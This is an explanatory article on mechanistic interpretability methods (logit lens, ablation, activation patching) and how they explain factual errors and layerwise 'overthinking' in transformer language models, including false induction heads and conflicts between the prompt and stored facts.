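# Mechanistic explanations of factual errors and overthinking in transformer language models

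## What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a wrong answer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal calculations. Many studies in the field explain what language models do correctly, such as recalling a fact. Others use the same methods to find the parts of the network that produced a wrong answer. Proposed causes include components that copy false text from the prompt, stored facts that never reach the output, and late stages of processing that displace a correct prediction. Critics reply that much of this evidence shows where in the network an error becomes visible, which may not be where it began.

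Suppose a language model continues the text "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto". A mechanistic explanation of this error must name components inside the network and state what each one contributed to the scores of "Toronto" and "Ottawa". It should also predict what the model would output if someone changed one of those components, so that an experiment could show the explanation to be wrong. The error may well have arisen because Toronto is larger and more famous than Ottawa, and so training text probably mentions it more often alongside Canada, but this explanation describes the training data, not how the network produced the answer.

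### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without access to the others.

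Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total at that position, which researchers call the residual stream. If h(l) is the residual stream on entering layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention outputs + MLP output

The formula leaves out some rescaling steps, known as layer normalisation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that it follows from the formula that the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since, and that the heads within a layer work independently of each other.

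After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The model makes such a prediction at every position, but only the one at the last position continues the text. In the Canada prompt, the last position holds the word "is". Information about the country starts at an earlier position, and only attention heads can move it to the last one.

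Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split a logit, at least approximately, into contributions from individual components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends tracking the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A component that adds 1 to this difference does so whatever the other components add, but its effect on the right answer's probability depends heavily on how close the logits already were.

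### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The model normally applies its output step only once, at the end. The logit lens, a technique that dates from 2020, applies the same step to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h(l)))

The result is the prediction the model would have made if the remaining layers had added nothing. Computing it at every layer shows how the prediction changes. For example, "Ottawa" might rank first for some layers and then fall below another answer.

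The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode information in the form that the output step expects, and sometimes they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M. The logit lens was also systematically biased. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities diverged from those of the final layer by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model differed from one roughly 75 times its size by only 0.0068 bits.

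Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

Here A(l) is a matrix and b(l) is a vector. The researchers freeze the model's weights and train only the correction, so that the reading at each layer comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong. Training therefore does not reward the lens for adding correct answers of its own, which is important for any claim that a correct answer was present in the middle of the network and then disappeared.

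Both lenses are used only to observe the model, not to intervene on it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, which presents a teaching tool for these methods, that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Changing a component and running the model again

To learn what a component does to the output, researchers intervene on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the network run. Something has to stand in for the missing output, and there are three common choices:

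- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of other inputs.
- Resample ablation substitutes its output on one particular other input.

The choice of replacement value can matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the network, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may rely on that constant, and zeroing the head then does damage that has little to do with the question under study.

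Activation patching is more targeted. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect and three runs of the model. The clean run produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted run uses an altered prompt and loses that behaviour. The patched run repeats one of these with a single internal value copied from the other. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests aren't equivalent. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

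*PatchLens* gives a small example in which a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it at the same layer in the Colosseum prompt, and the model then predicted "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that vector and "Paris" only third, so its top-ranked word was a poor guide to how the vector would affect the prediction.

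In a well-known variant, the researcher corrupts the input by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the standard case, in which noise on "Space Needle" makes the model unlikely to predict "Seattle". The researcher then restores internal values one at a time to see which of them bring "Seattle" back. Testing values individually can miss interactions between components, a limit that *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out mathematically.

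The end product of such experiments is often a circuit. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and define a circuit as a part of that graph. In practice, a circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour on one range of prompts. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists. A circuit that passes this test isn't necessarily the smallest possible one, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim it is.

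### The Canada example in numbers

The following figures are invented. They describe a 24-layer model that answers "Toronto", and we assume that components missing from the table add nothing to either city's logit.

| Component | Adds to "Ottawa" | Adds to "Toronto" | Ottawa's lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector and layers 1–8 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| MLPs in layers 9–14 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
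| A head in layer 15 that reads from "Canada" | +4.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Layers 16–20 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| A head in layer 21 | −0.5 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Layers 22–24 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |

If only these two tokens compete, "Toronto" ends with a probability of 73%. The logit lens gives "Ottawa" 92% after layer 20 and shows the order reversing at layer 21. This rules out the simplest explanation, that nothing in the network ever favoured "Ottawa". But the lens is applied to the whole layer's sum, so it can't identify the head. Splitting the logits by component, as the table does, identifies the head but only measures what it added in this run. Layers 22–24 take the head's output as part of their input, and observing the run can't show what they would have done without it.

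We can answer that by zero-ablating the head. If the outputs of the last three layers don't change, the logits become 8.5 for "Ottawa" and 6.0 for "Toronto", and the model gives the right answer. Suppose that on an average prompt the head adds 0.2 to "Ottawa" and 1.2 to "Toronto". Mean ablation puts those amounts back, which shrinks the lead of "Ottawa" from 2.5 to 1.5. Of the 3.5 points that zero ablation gained, 1.0 came from removing the head's average effect in favour of "Toronto", which isn't specific to this question.

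The last three layers may behave differently once the head is ablated. Other heads sometimes take over part of an ablated head's work, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which this compensated for about 70% of the loss. That much compensation would leave "Ottawa" ahead by only 0.05. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a logit difference can improve because an intervention damages the model and lowers the logit of the top answer. Most of the gain here comes from a drop in the logit for "Toronto", so a careful researcher would check that the model still answers other questions correctly without the head.

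The ablation shows that the late head was necessary for the error on this prompt, but not why it favoured "Toronto". The model would also have answered "Ottawa" with the late head in place if the head in layer 15 had added 5.5 to "Ottawa" instead of 4.0. The same table therefore supports describing the error as interference by a late head or as weak recall.

### How a correct answer normally gets there

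Calling recall weak assumes some account of how successful recall works. The usual account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) and has three steps. In the Canada prompt, MLPs in the early layers would first enrich the vector at "Canada" with many attributes associated with the country. Information about the relation, here "capital of", would then reach the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers would use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Ottawa", from the enriched vector.

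The researchers tested this on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 factual prompts for each. To find out when information moves, they blocked the last position from attending to other positions over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens cut it by 35–45%, and that effect peaked in earlier layers, which is why they place the relation before the extraction.

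For the enrichment step, they applied the output step to the subject's vector and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share approached 50% in the higher layers. Zeroing early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced it by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. For the extraction step, they checked whether the token most favoured by an attention update matched the model's eventual answer. The two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. When an attention update matched the answer, that token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were doing more than passing along a finished answer.

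These measurements rely on the same projection into vocabulary that makes the logit lens unreliable in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. The measurements also include only prompts that the model answered correctly, which is a more important limitation for studying errors. The three steps therefore suggest where recall might fail, but don't show that it does.

The account also does not hold for every prompt or model family. For prompts about capitals, Lv and colleagues describe a different last stage in GPT-2 small, in which two attention heads bring the country's name to the final position and a later MLP turns the country into its capital, though one of the heads can do some of this conversion too. A failure of the last step in the Canada example would therefore be mainly in attention under the first account and mainly in an MLP under theirs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers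 Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-based models but finds that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention.

### Whether the model had the fact at all

A factual hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that contradicts facts about the world, can arise because the model never learned the fact or despite its having learned it. Only the second case can be a failure of recall. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated the two by asking each of three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) every question six times. They counted the knowledge as missing if the right answer never appeared and as present if it appeared every time, and they set aside everything in between.

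Putting the known questions into altered prompts changed between 4% and 24% of the answers from right to wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Error rates were highest when the prompt already contained false answers, but an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise", shown with one worked example, also produced some errors. Under that prompt, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

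Adding an instruction to answer factually, whatever the problems in the text, corrected 9–51% of the errors made despite knowledge but at most 3.2% of those from missing knowledge. Some of this gap comes from how the errors were sorted, since the model had already failed each question in the second group six times. Still, the gap is what we would expect if the model had a correct answer to recover only in the first group.

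"Knowledge" here means only reliably producing the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in different terms. It calls an error a confabulation if the model gets the answer wrong regardless of any change short of further training, and suggests that the relevant memory is "absent or inaccessible". Questioning alone can't show which, because the model fails to produce the fact in either case. This is one reason to examine the model's internals.

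### Two meanings of "overthinking"

If a model has the fact but answers wrongly, and a lens finds the right answer at a middle layer, then the answer was lost in the later layers. Researchers call this overthinking. This layerwise overthinking happens within the computation of a single token, when an intermediate layer's prediction is more accurate than the final layer's. It involves no decision to continue, because every token normally passes through every layer. Researchers also use "overthinking" to describe models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may reach the right answer and then keep generating steps, which takes time and sometimes leads to a wrong conclusion.

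The layerwise meaning of *overthinking* comes from research on early exits, which save computation by stopping a network once its prediction is good enough. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers at different depths of image-recognition networks. They called overthinking wasteful when an early prediction was already right and the remaining layers were redundant, and destructive when a correct early prediction became a wrong final one. One network's final prediction was right for 59% of test images, but at least one of its seven predictions (six early and one final) was right for 75%.

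The 75% figure overstates the accuracy anyone could recover, because it assumes a perfect way to choose which of the seven predictions to trust. At least one of seven predictions will also be right more often than a single prediction. When Kaya and colleagues used the practical rule of stopping at the first classifier whose confidence passed a threshold, the same network's accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 60.4%.

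Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied the idea to language models, using the logit lens in place of trained classifiers. Kaya and colleagues had looked at whether individual images lost a correct prediction, whereas Halawi and colleagues compared each layer's average accuracy over a dataset. This standard is stricter because it requires later layers to spoil more answers than they correct. Later layers did so when prompts contained wrongly labelled examples, and Halawi and colleagues attributed part of the lost accuracy to attention heads that copy the false labels.

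## Prompts with wrongly labelled examples: attention heads that copy false labels

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. A prompt might show several film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and end with a new review for the model to label. If the labels in the examples are wrong, the model tends to repeat the mistake, even when it could have labelled the new review correctly without any examples. This makes false labels convenient for studying errors. Halawi and colleagues could run the same model on the same questions with right and wrong labels and look for where in the network the two runs diverged.

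### Labels that are wrong in a consistent way

The experiments used 14 text classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, inference between sentences, and topics. To make a false prompt, Halawi and colleagues moved every label one step around a cycle, so that within a prompt all items from one class received the same wrong label. In a news dataset, for instance, all business articles might be labelled "Science" and all science articles "World". They call this the permuted-labels setting. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples each (up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which has a lower limit on prompt length).

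They tested 11 models. Eight were pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, four sizes of Pythia, and Llama 2 7B. The other three were versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX with extra training to follow instructions.

Language models are often biased towards one label whatever the input, so raw accuracy can change a lot with the wording of a prompt. Halawi and colleagues therefore measured calibrated accuracy. On a task with two labels, an item counts as correct if the model gives the correct label a higher probability than that label's median probability across the dataset. For example, if the median probability of "True" is 0.7, an item whose answer is "True" counts as correct only if the model gives "True" a probability above 0.7. This measures how well the model distinguishes the classes, but an item can count as correct even when the model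 would output the wrong label.

With 40 examples, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The loss was 15 points when each label was random and 12 points when half the labels were correct. The model's answers suggest that it was copying the false labels rather than simply being confused by them. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that the examples pointed to about twice as often after 40 examples as with none.

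### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. With correct examples, accuracy tended to rise with depth. With false examples, it followed almost the same curve through the early layers, then fell. The curves separate at what they call the critical layer, defined as the first layer where the accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt reaches half its final size.

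In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the separation came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. The position barely changed between tasks as different as sentiment and topic classification, which suggests that the models handle the examples similarly across tasks.

Stopping early usually improved accuracy, as expected if later layers spoil the prediction. With false examples, GPT-J's prediction after 16 layers was more accurate than its final prediction on all but one dataset, and Llama 2 7B's prediction after layer 19 was more accurate on all 14. The effect appeared in small and large models and persisted after instruction tuning, though it was less consistent in other models. Pythia-6.9B, for example, improved on 11 of 16 tasks, a count that includes two toy tasks. The effect also depended on the prompt's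 wording. When Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for one sentiment dataset, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of them, while four showed no such pattern and one gave poor results even with correct labels.

Belrose and colleagues later applied their tuned lens to the same setting and again found overthinking, including in a BLOOM model. The logit lens can mislead, but this result makes it unlikely that the logit lens alone explains the drop in accuracy.

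### Late heads or late MLPs

The lens can't show whether the attention heads or the MLPs in the late layers reduce accuracy. Halawi and colleagues tested the two separately by zero-ablating one or the other in all the late layers, defined as those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy, in percent, with permuted labels.

| Model | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
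|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late MLPs had almost no effect. This is good evidence that attention caused most of the harm from GPT-J's late layers. With correct labels, removing the late heads lowered the model's score only from 65.5% to 64.5%.

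By contrast, removing late heads did not help GPT-NeoX. None of its three changes exceeds one point, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points on each figure. GPT-NeoX did overthink somewhat, since its prediction after layer 27 beat its final one on 14 of 16 tasks. But the evidence that late heads in particular are responsible comes mainly from GPT-J, with some support from GPT2-XL.

Even in GPT-J, the late heads account for less than half of the harm. Removing them shrank the gap between correct and false prompts from about 28 points to 17. Only attention can carry information from the examples to the last position, so the information behind the remaining 17 points must have reached that position by layer 16.

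### What makes a head a false induction head

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues started from a known component, the induction head, which finds an earlier match for the current text and copies what followed it. If "Llama" was followed by "2" earlier in a document, an induction head makes "2" more likely the next time "Llama" appears. In a classification prompt, the new item is rarely identical to an earlier one, so the head would need to find earlier items of the same class and copy their labels.

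They define a false induction head by three properties. It is label-attending, meaning it concentrates its attention on the labels in the examples. It is class-sensitive, meaning it attends more to labels that follow items of the same class as the new item. It is label-promoting, meaning it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

The prefix-matching score combines the first two properties in one number. For a head h, a new item x, and examples x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, it is

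PM(h) = (attention from x to labels of same-class examples) − (attention from x to labels of other-class examples) / (number of labels − 1)

The division is needed because a balanced prompt with three labels has twice as many examples from the other classes as from the correct one. Without it, a head that ignored class would score below zero.

This example uses invented attention weights. The task is to sort words into plants, sports and animals, but the label on each example in the prompt is shifted one step around that cycle of categories. The new word to classify is "carrot".

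| Example | False label shown | Attention, head A | Attention, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| onion | sport | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| leek | sport | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| tennis | animal | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| rugby | animal | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| goat | plant | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| heron | plant | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Head A puts 0.55 of its attention on the labels after "onion" and "leek" and 0.20 on the other four, so its score is 0.55 − 0.20/2 = 0.45. Head B also puts most of its attention on labels, but regardless of class, so it scores 0.24 − 0.48/2 = 0. A head that attended to the words "onion" and "leek" rather than their labels would also score about zero. If head A then copies what it attends to, it will make the model more likely to call a carrot a sport.

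The formula doesn't depend on whether a label is true. If the prompt had labelled onions and leeks as plants, the same attention weights would have given head A the same score, and copying would have helped. "False" therefore describes what the head copies in a particular prompt, not a permanent defect of the head.

### Removing five heads

Halawi and colleagues computed the score for every head using a toy dataset similar to the one above. In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. They then zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and tested the model on the 14 real datasets.

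Removing the five heads shrank the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct examples fell by only about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads instead barely improved accuracy on false prompts and sometimes widened the gap. Removing the original five also cut the gap for other kinds of bad prompt, by an average of 31% with random labels and 15% with half-correct ones.

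They chose the heads on one dataset and tested them on others, so the result can't come from picking heads that happened to help on the test data. The comparison with random heads is a weaker check, because removing any late head may have a different effect from removing an early one. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends also comparing with heads from the same layers.

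To test the third property, Halawi and colleagues applied the output step to each head's output separately and measured how much more it favoured the permuted label than the correct one. The five heads averaged 6.5 logits in favour of the permuted label, while a hundred random sets of five heads averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The heads clearly push towards the false label, but the result is weaker evidence of how much they add to the model's final scores, because the procedure normalises each head's output separately before converting it to logits, which removes information about its size.

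Together, these results are stronger evidence than the lens readings alone. They identify particular attention heads and what those heads attend to, and intervening on the heads changed the answers in the predicted direction. About 60% of the gap remains unexplained.

### Limits of the evidence

Halawi and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much of the gap remained. First, they may have missed some of the components involved. On the toy dataset, removing 15, 35 or 75 of the highest-scoring heads brought larger gains than removing five, which supports this explanation. Second, zero ablation may have pushed the network out of its normal states, lowering accuracy for unrelated reasons. They propose mean ablation as a next step.

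The setting is also artificial, because few real prompts contain dozens of examples that are all wrong in the same way. Halawi and colleagues reply that people do make systematic mistakes. For example, a beginner might use the wrong method name throughout a program, and a coding model that continues the program could copy the mistake. They also ran a small test on prompt injection, in which someone inserts text into a prompt to make the model ignore its instructions, and found that GPT-NeoX did better at layer 20 than at the final layer. Neither the coding example nor the test shows how much false induction heads contribute to errors in ordinary use.

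Some overthinking appeared even when every example was correct. Halawi and colleagues report that, with these prompts, stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets in all the models. False labels can't be the cause here, so some of the late decline with false prompts may also come from something other than copying. The researchers suspect a mismatch between general text prediction and classification, but they did not investigate it.

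Halawi and colleagues tested whether a model that sees permuted labels simply learns a new naming scheme, in which "Negative" is the word for a good review. If it does, the actual words shouldn't matter. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task and repeated the lens readings. When the examples were false, stopping early gave better than chance accuracy with the real words but not with "A" and "B".

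The correct answer in the middle layers therefore seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the label words, which the model learned in training. "A" has no such meaning, so the only mapping available to the model is the one in the examples. Late layers that follow that mapping are doing what the prompt asks. With real words the same behaviour counts as an error, because it overrides what the words mean. (A single false statement that contradicts a stored fact creates a related conflict, which the next section covers.)

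### Off-by-one addition: similar heads doing useful work

Whether copying a pattern from the prompt is a mistake depends on what the user wants. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a task that requires the model to follow "wrong" examples. Their prompts contained sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 2+3=6 and 5+1=7, and the model had to answer a new sum in the same way, for example 4+4=9.

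All six models tested learned to do this, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, the strongest of the six, were nearly perfect with eight examples. In the main tests, the required answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not copy it and had to infer an operation, "add one", and apply it to a new number.

To see how, Ye and colleagues examined Gemma-2 9B with path patching, a form of activation patching that passes a replaced value only to chosen later components. They found three groups of attention heads and propose that they work as follows:

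- Previous-token heads act at the answer in each example. They attend to the equals sign just before it, where the model has already begun to predict the ordinary sum, and so register that the printed answer differs from the expected one.
- Function induction heads act at the final equals sign. They attend to the answers in the earlier examples and write the "add one" operation into the residual stream.
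- Consolidation heads sit in the last few layers, where they appear to combine this operation with the rest of the computation into a final answer.

The first two groups have the same structure as an ordinary induction head and the component that feeds it. They carry a function rather than a token, so Ye and colleagues call the mechanism function induction.

Ablation gave a much cleaner result than in the false-label experiments. With 16 examples, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on an ordinary addition prompt, off-by-one accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little. Zero ablation and mean ablation gave the same figures, so at least in this task the effect doesn't depend on the choice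 of replacement value.

No single head performed the whole "add one" operation. Ye and colleagues added the output of one head at a time to an unrelated prompt where the model would normally repeat a digit x. One head raised the score of x+1, another lowered the score of x−1, and a third raised the scores of all digits above x. The result looked like "add one" only when they added the outputs of nine heads together. Their proposed circuit is also incomplete, as it reproduces about 78% of the false sums' effect on the model's preference between the two answers. Including six more heads, found by a further search, raised that to 89%.

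Ye and colleagues compare their findings with the false-label experiments by treating both tasks as having two steps. The model first works out the ordinary answer (the true topic, or the true sum) and then applies a change it has inferred from the examples (a swap of labels, or an increase of one). On this view, Halawi and colleagues found heads that perform the second step, and other heads probably prepare the information for them and process their output. That could partly explain why removing five heads left most of the gap in place.

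Ye and colleagues tested the six heads on other tasks and found that removing them sharply reduced accuracy on a letter-shifting cipher, on multiple-choice questions where every answer moves along by one letter, and on addition in base 8. Disabling such heads to make a model more truthful could therefore damage abilities that users want.

The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Ye and colleagues studied heads in a different model and did not test the five GPT-J heads on ciphers. Base-8 addition is a poor example of a useful ability, and the cipher a better one, because Gemma failed to make the necessary correction in more than 80% of the sums that needed one. The small loss that Halawi and colleagues measured with correct labels is not very reassuring. In those prompts the examples agree with the ordinary meaning of the labels, whereas the heads are most likely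 to be needed when a prompt legitimately asks for something unusual.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models still follow false labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight whose labels were systematically inverted. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with inverted ones. The model followed the false labels on about half of the items. The experiments measured only outputs, so they do not show whether the same kind of head causes the problem.

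*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) is the closest later test of the internal account. It used a more extreme prompt, in which all eight examples carried the same label, such as "cat", and the model then had to classify a description of a dog. Accuracy fell to 12% or lower in all six models, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy measured with the logit lens was nearly 100% at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14, much like the rise and fall that Halawi and colleagues saw.

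Liu scored only items whose right answer was "dog", so a middle layer that ranked "dog" above "cat" for every input would also have produced the 100% figure. With balanced labels, accuracy likewise fell from about 100% in the middle to 49% at the end, which such a bias might produce. Liu argues that using the same lens in both conditions cancels any bias. That supports the comparison between the two conditions, but it doesn't show that the middle layers had identified the animal. Calibrated accuracy would have helped test this.

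Liu's interventions don't depend on the lens, and their results are mixed. In Pythia-1B, replacing the outputs of four heads with their values from a balanced prompt recovered 88% of the lost probability of "dog". But zeroing the heads that contributed most directly to the wrong answer left that probability near zero, perhaps because other heads compensated. It also lowered accuracy on balanced prompts. If the five-head experiment in GPT-J had turned out this way, the argument for false induction heads would have been much weaker.

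Another of Liu's results suggests that class-sensitive copying is only part of what happens. When the examples were labelled with a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", models put 42–67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". Although there was no single false label to copy, heads that attend to labels regardless of class, like head B in the invented example, could still produce this result. Halawi and colleagues also observed heads with this attention pattern, but their definition of a false induction head excludes them.

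Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the most detailed account so far of how newer models use labelled examples, based on Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Most of their prompts used arbitrary labels, so there was no false answer to explain, but the main components are familiar. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 heads in the upper layers attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the new item and copy those labels. Gao and Gao call these heads readers and describe them as induction heads keyed on a class. False induction heads are defined in nearly the same way, except that the labels they copy are false.

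The number of heads differs. Gao and Gao measured the margin between the two labels as a difference in log-probability, where a margin of 2 means that the model considers the right label about seven times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers barely changed it. Removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. No head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 directly, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. If the effect is spread across heads in a similar way in GPT-J, we would expect removing five heads to close only part of the gap. Even for plain copying of repeated text, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) attributes only 60.8% of the ability to five identified induction heads, with the rest spread over heads that individually have little effect.

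Gao and Gao also found about two dozen "brake" heads that push against whichever label came last in the prompt. Removing them nearly tripled the margin and left the model biased towards the most recent label. An account that includes only the heads promoting a false label may therefore miss others that work against it. When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, the readers and brakes accounted for the part of the margin that depended on the examples, while the part that depended on the meaning of the words came from elsewhere in the network. This fits the earlier test, in which the correct middle-layer answer disappeared when the labels were "A" and "B", which had no relevant meaning.

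One finding seems to contradict the claim that removing GPT-J's false induction heads does little harm. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish heads that help a model recognise which labels are possible from heads that help it choose the right one. In Llama-3 8B, induction heads overlapped mostly with the first group. When Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of that group, the share of outputs that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top induction heads had a similar effect and greatly reduced accuracy on correctly labelled prompts.

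The teams measured accuracy differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model output something other than a valid label. Calibrated accuracy compares a label's probability only with that label's own typical probability, so it would hardly change if every label became less likely to the same degree. The five-head ablation could therefore have made GPT-J less likely to answer with a label without much effect on calibrated accuracy. Yang and colleagues also removed a larger share of heads and selected induction heads by a different score.

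Models may not need attention heads to show this behaviour. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that Mamba2, a state-space model without a transformer's attention layers, also learned flipped labels from examples, although models with attention gained more from each additional example.

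## A false statement in the prompt against a fact in memory

A single false sentence in the prompt can change a model's answer. A model that normally completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple" may answer "Google" if the prompt begins with the false claim that Google developed the iPhone. Two processes then compete to determine the next token. Recall raises the score of "Apple" using what the model learned about the iPhone in training, while attention heads raise the score of "Google" by copying the word from the earlier sentence. Both processes add to the residual stream at the last position, and the model outputs the word with the higher final logit.

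As with labelled examples, copying is sometimes what the user wants, for instance when the prompt corrects an outdated fact.

### Tracing the competition through the network

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied this conflict using 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They took facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives, and kept only those that had one-token answers and that the model completed correctly without the false sentence. GPT-2 small ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of prompts, and the much larger Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

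They first applied the logit lens at every layer and token position. In GPT-2's early layers, the true word had its highest logit at the subject ("iPhone"), and the false word had its highest logit where it appeared in the prompt. By the late layers, both words had their highest logits at the last position, where their average logits rose from below 1 to about 15. The false word began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. The true word's logit kept rising too, which suggests that the false statement outweighed recall without shutting it down. This evidence isn't conclusive, because logits can rise for many words at once without making any of them more probable.

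Attention contributed more than the MLPs to the false word's lead, and a few heads accounted for most of that contribution. Several heads in layers 7 to 10 promoted the false word. Two others, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), supplied almost 70% of the total push towards the true word.

These two heads favour "Apple", but they attended mainly to "Google" rather than to "iPhone", where the stored fact first becomes visible. They lowered the logit for "Google" without giving "Apple" any special boost. If "Google" has a logit of 15 and "Apple" has 14, a head that subtracts 2 from "Google" puts "Apple" ahead even if it adds nothing to "Apple".

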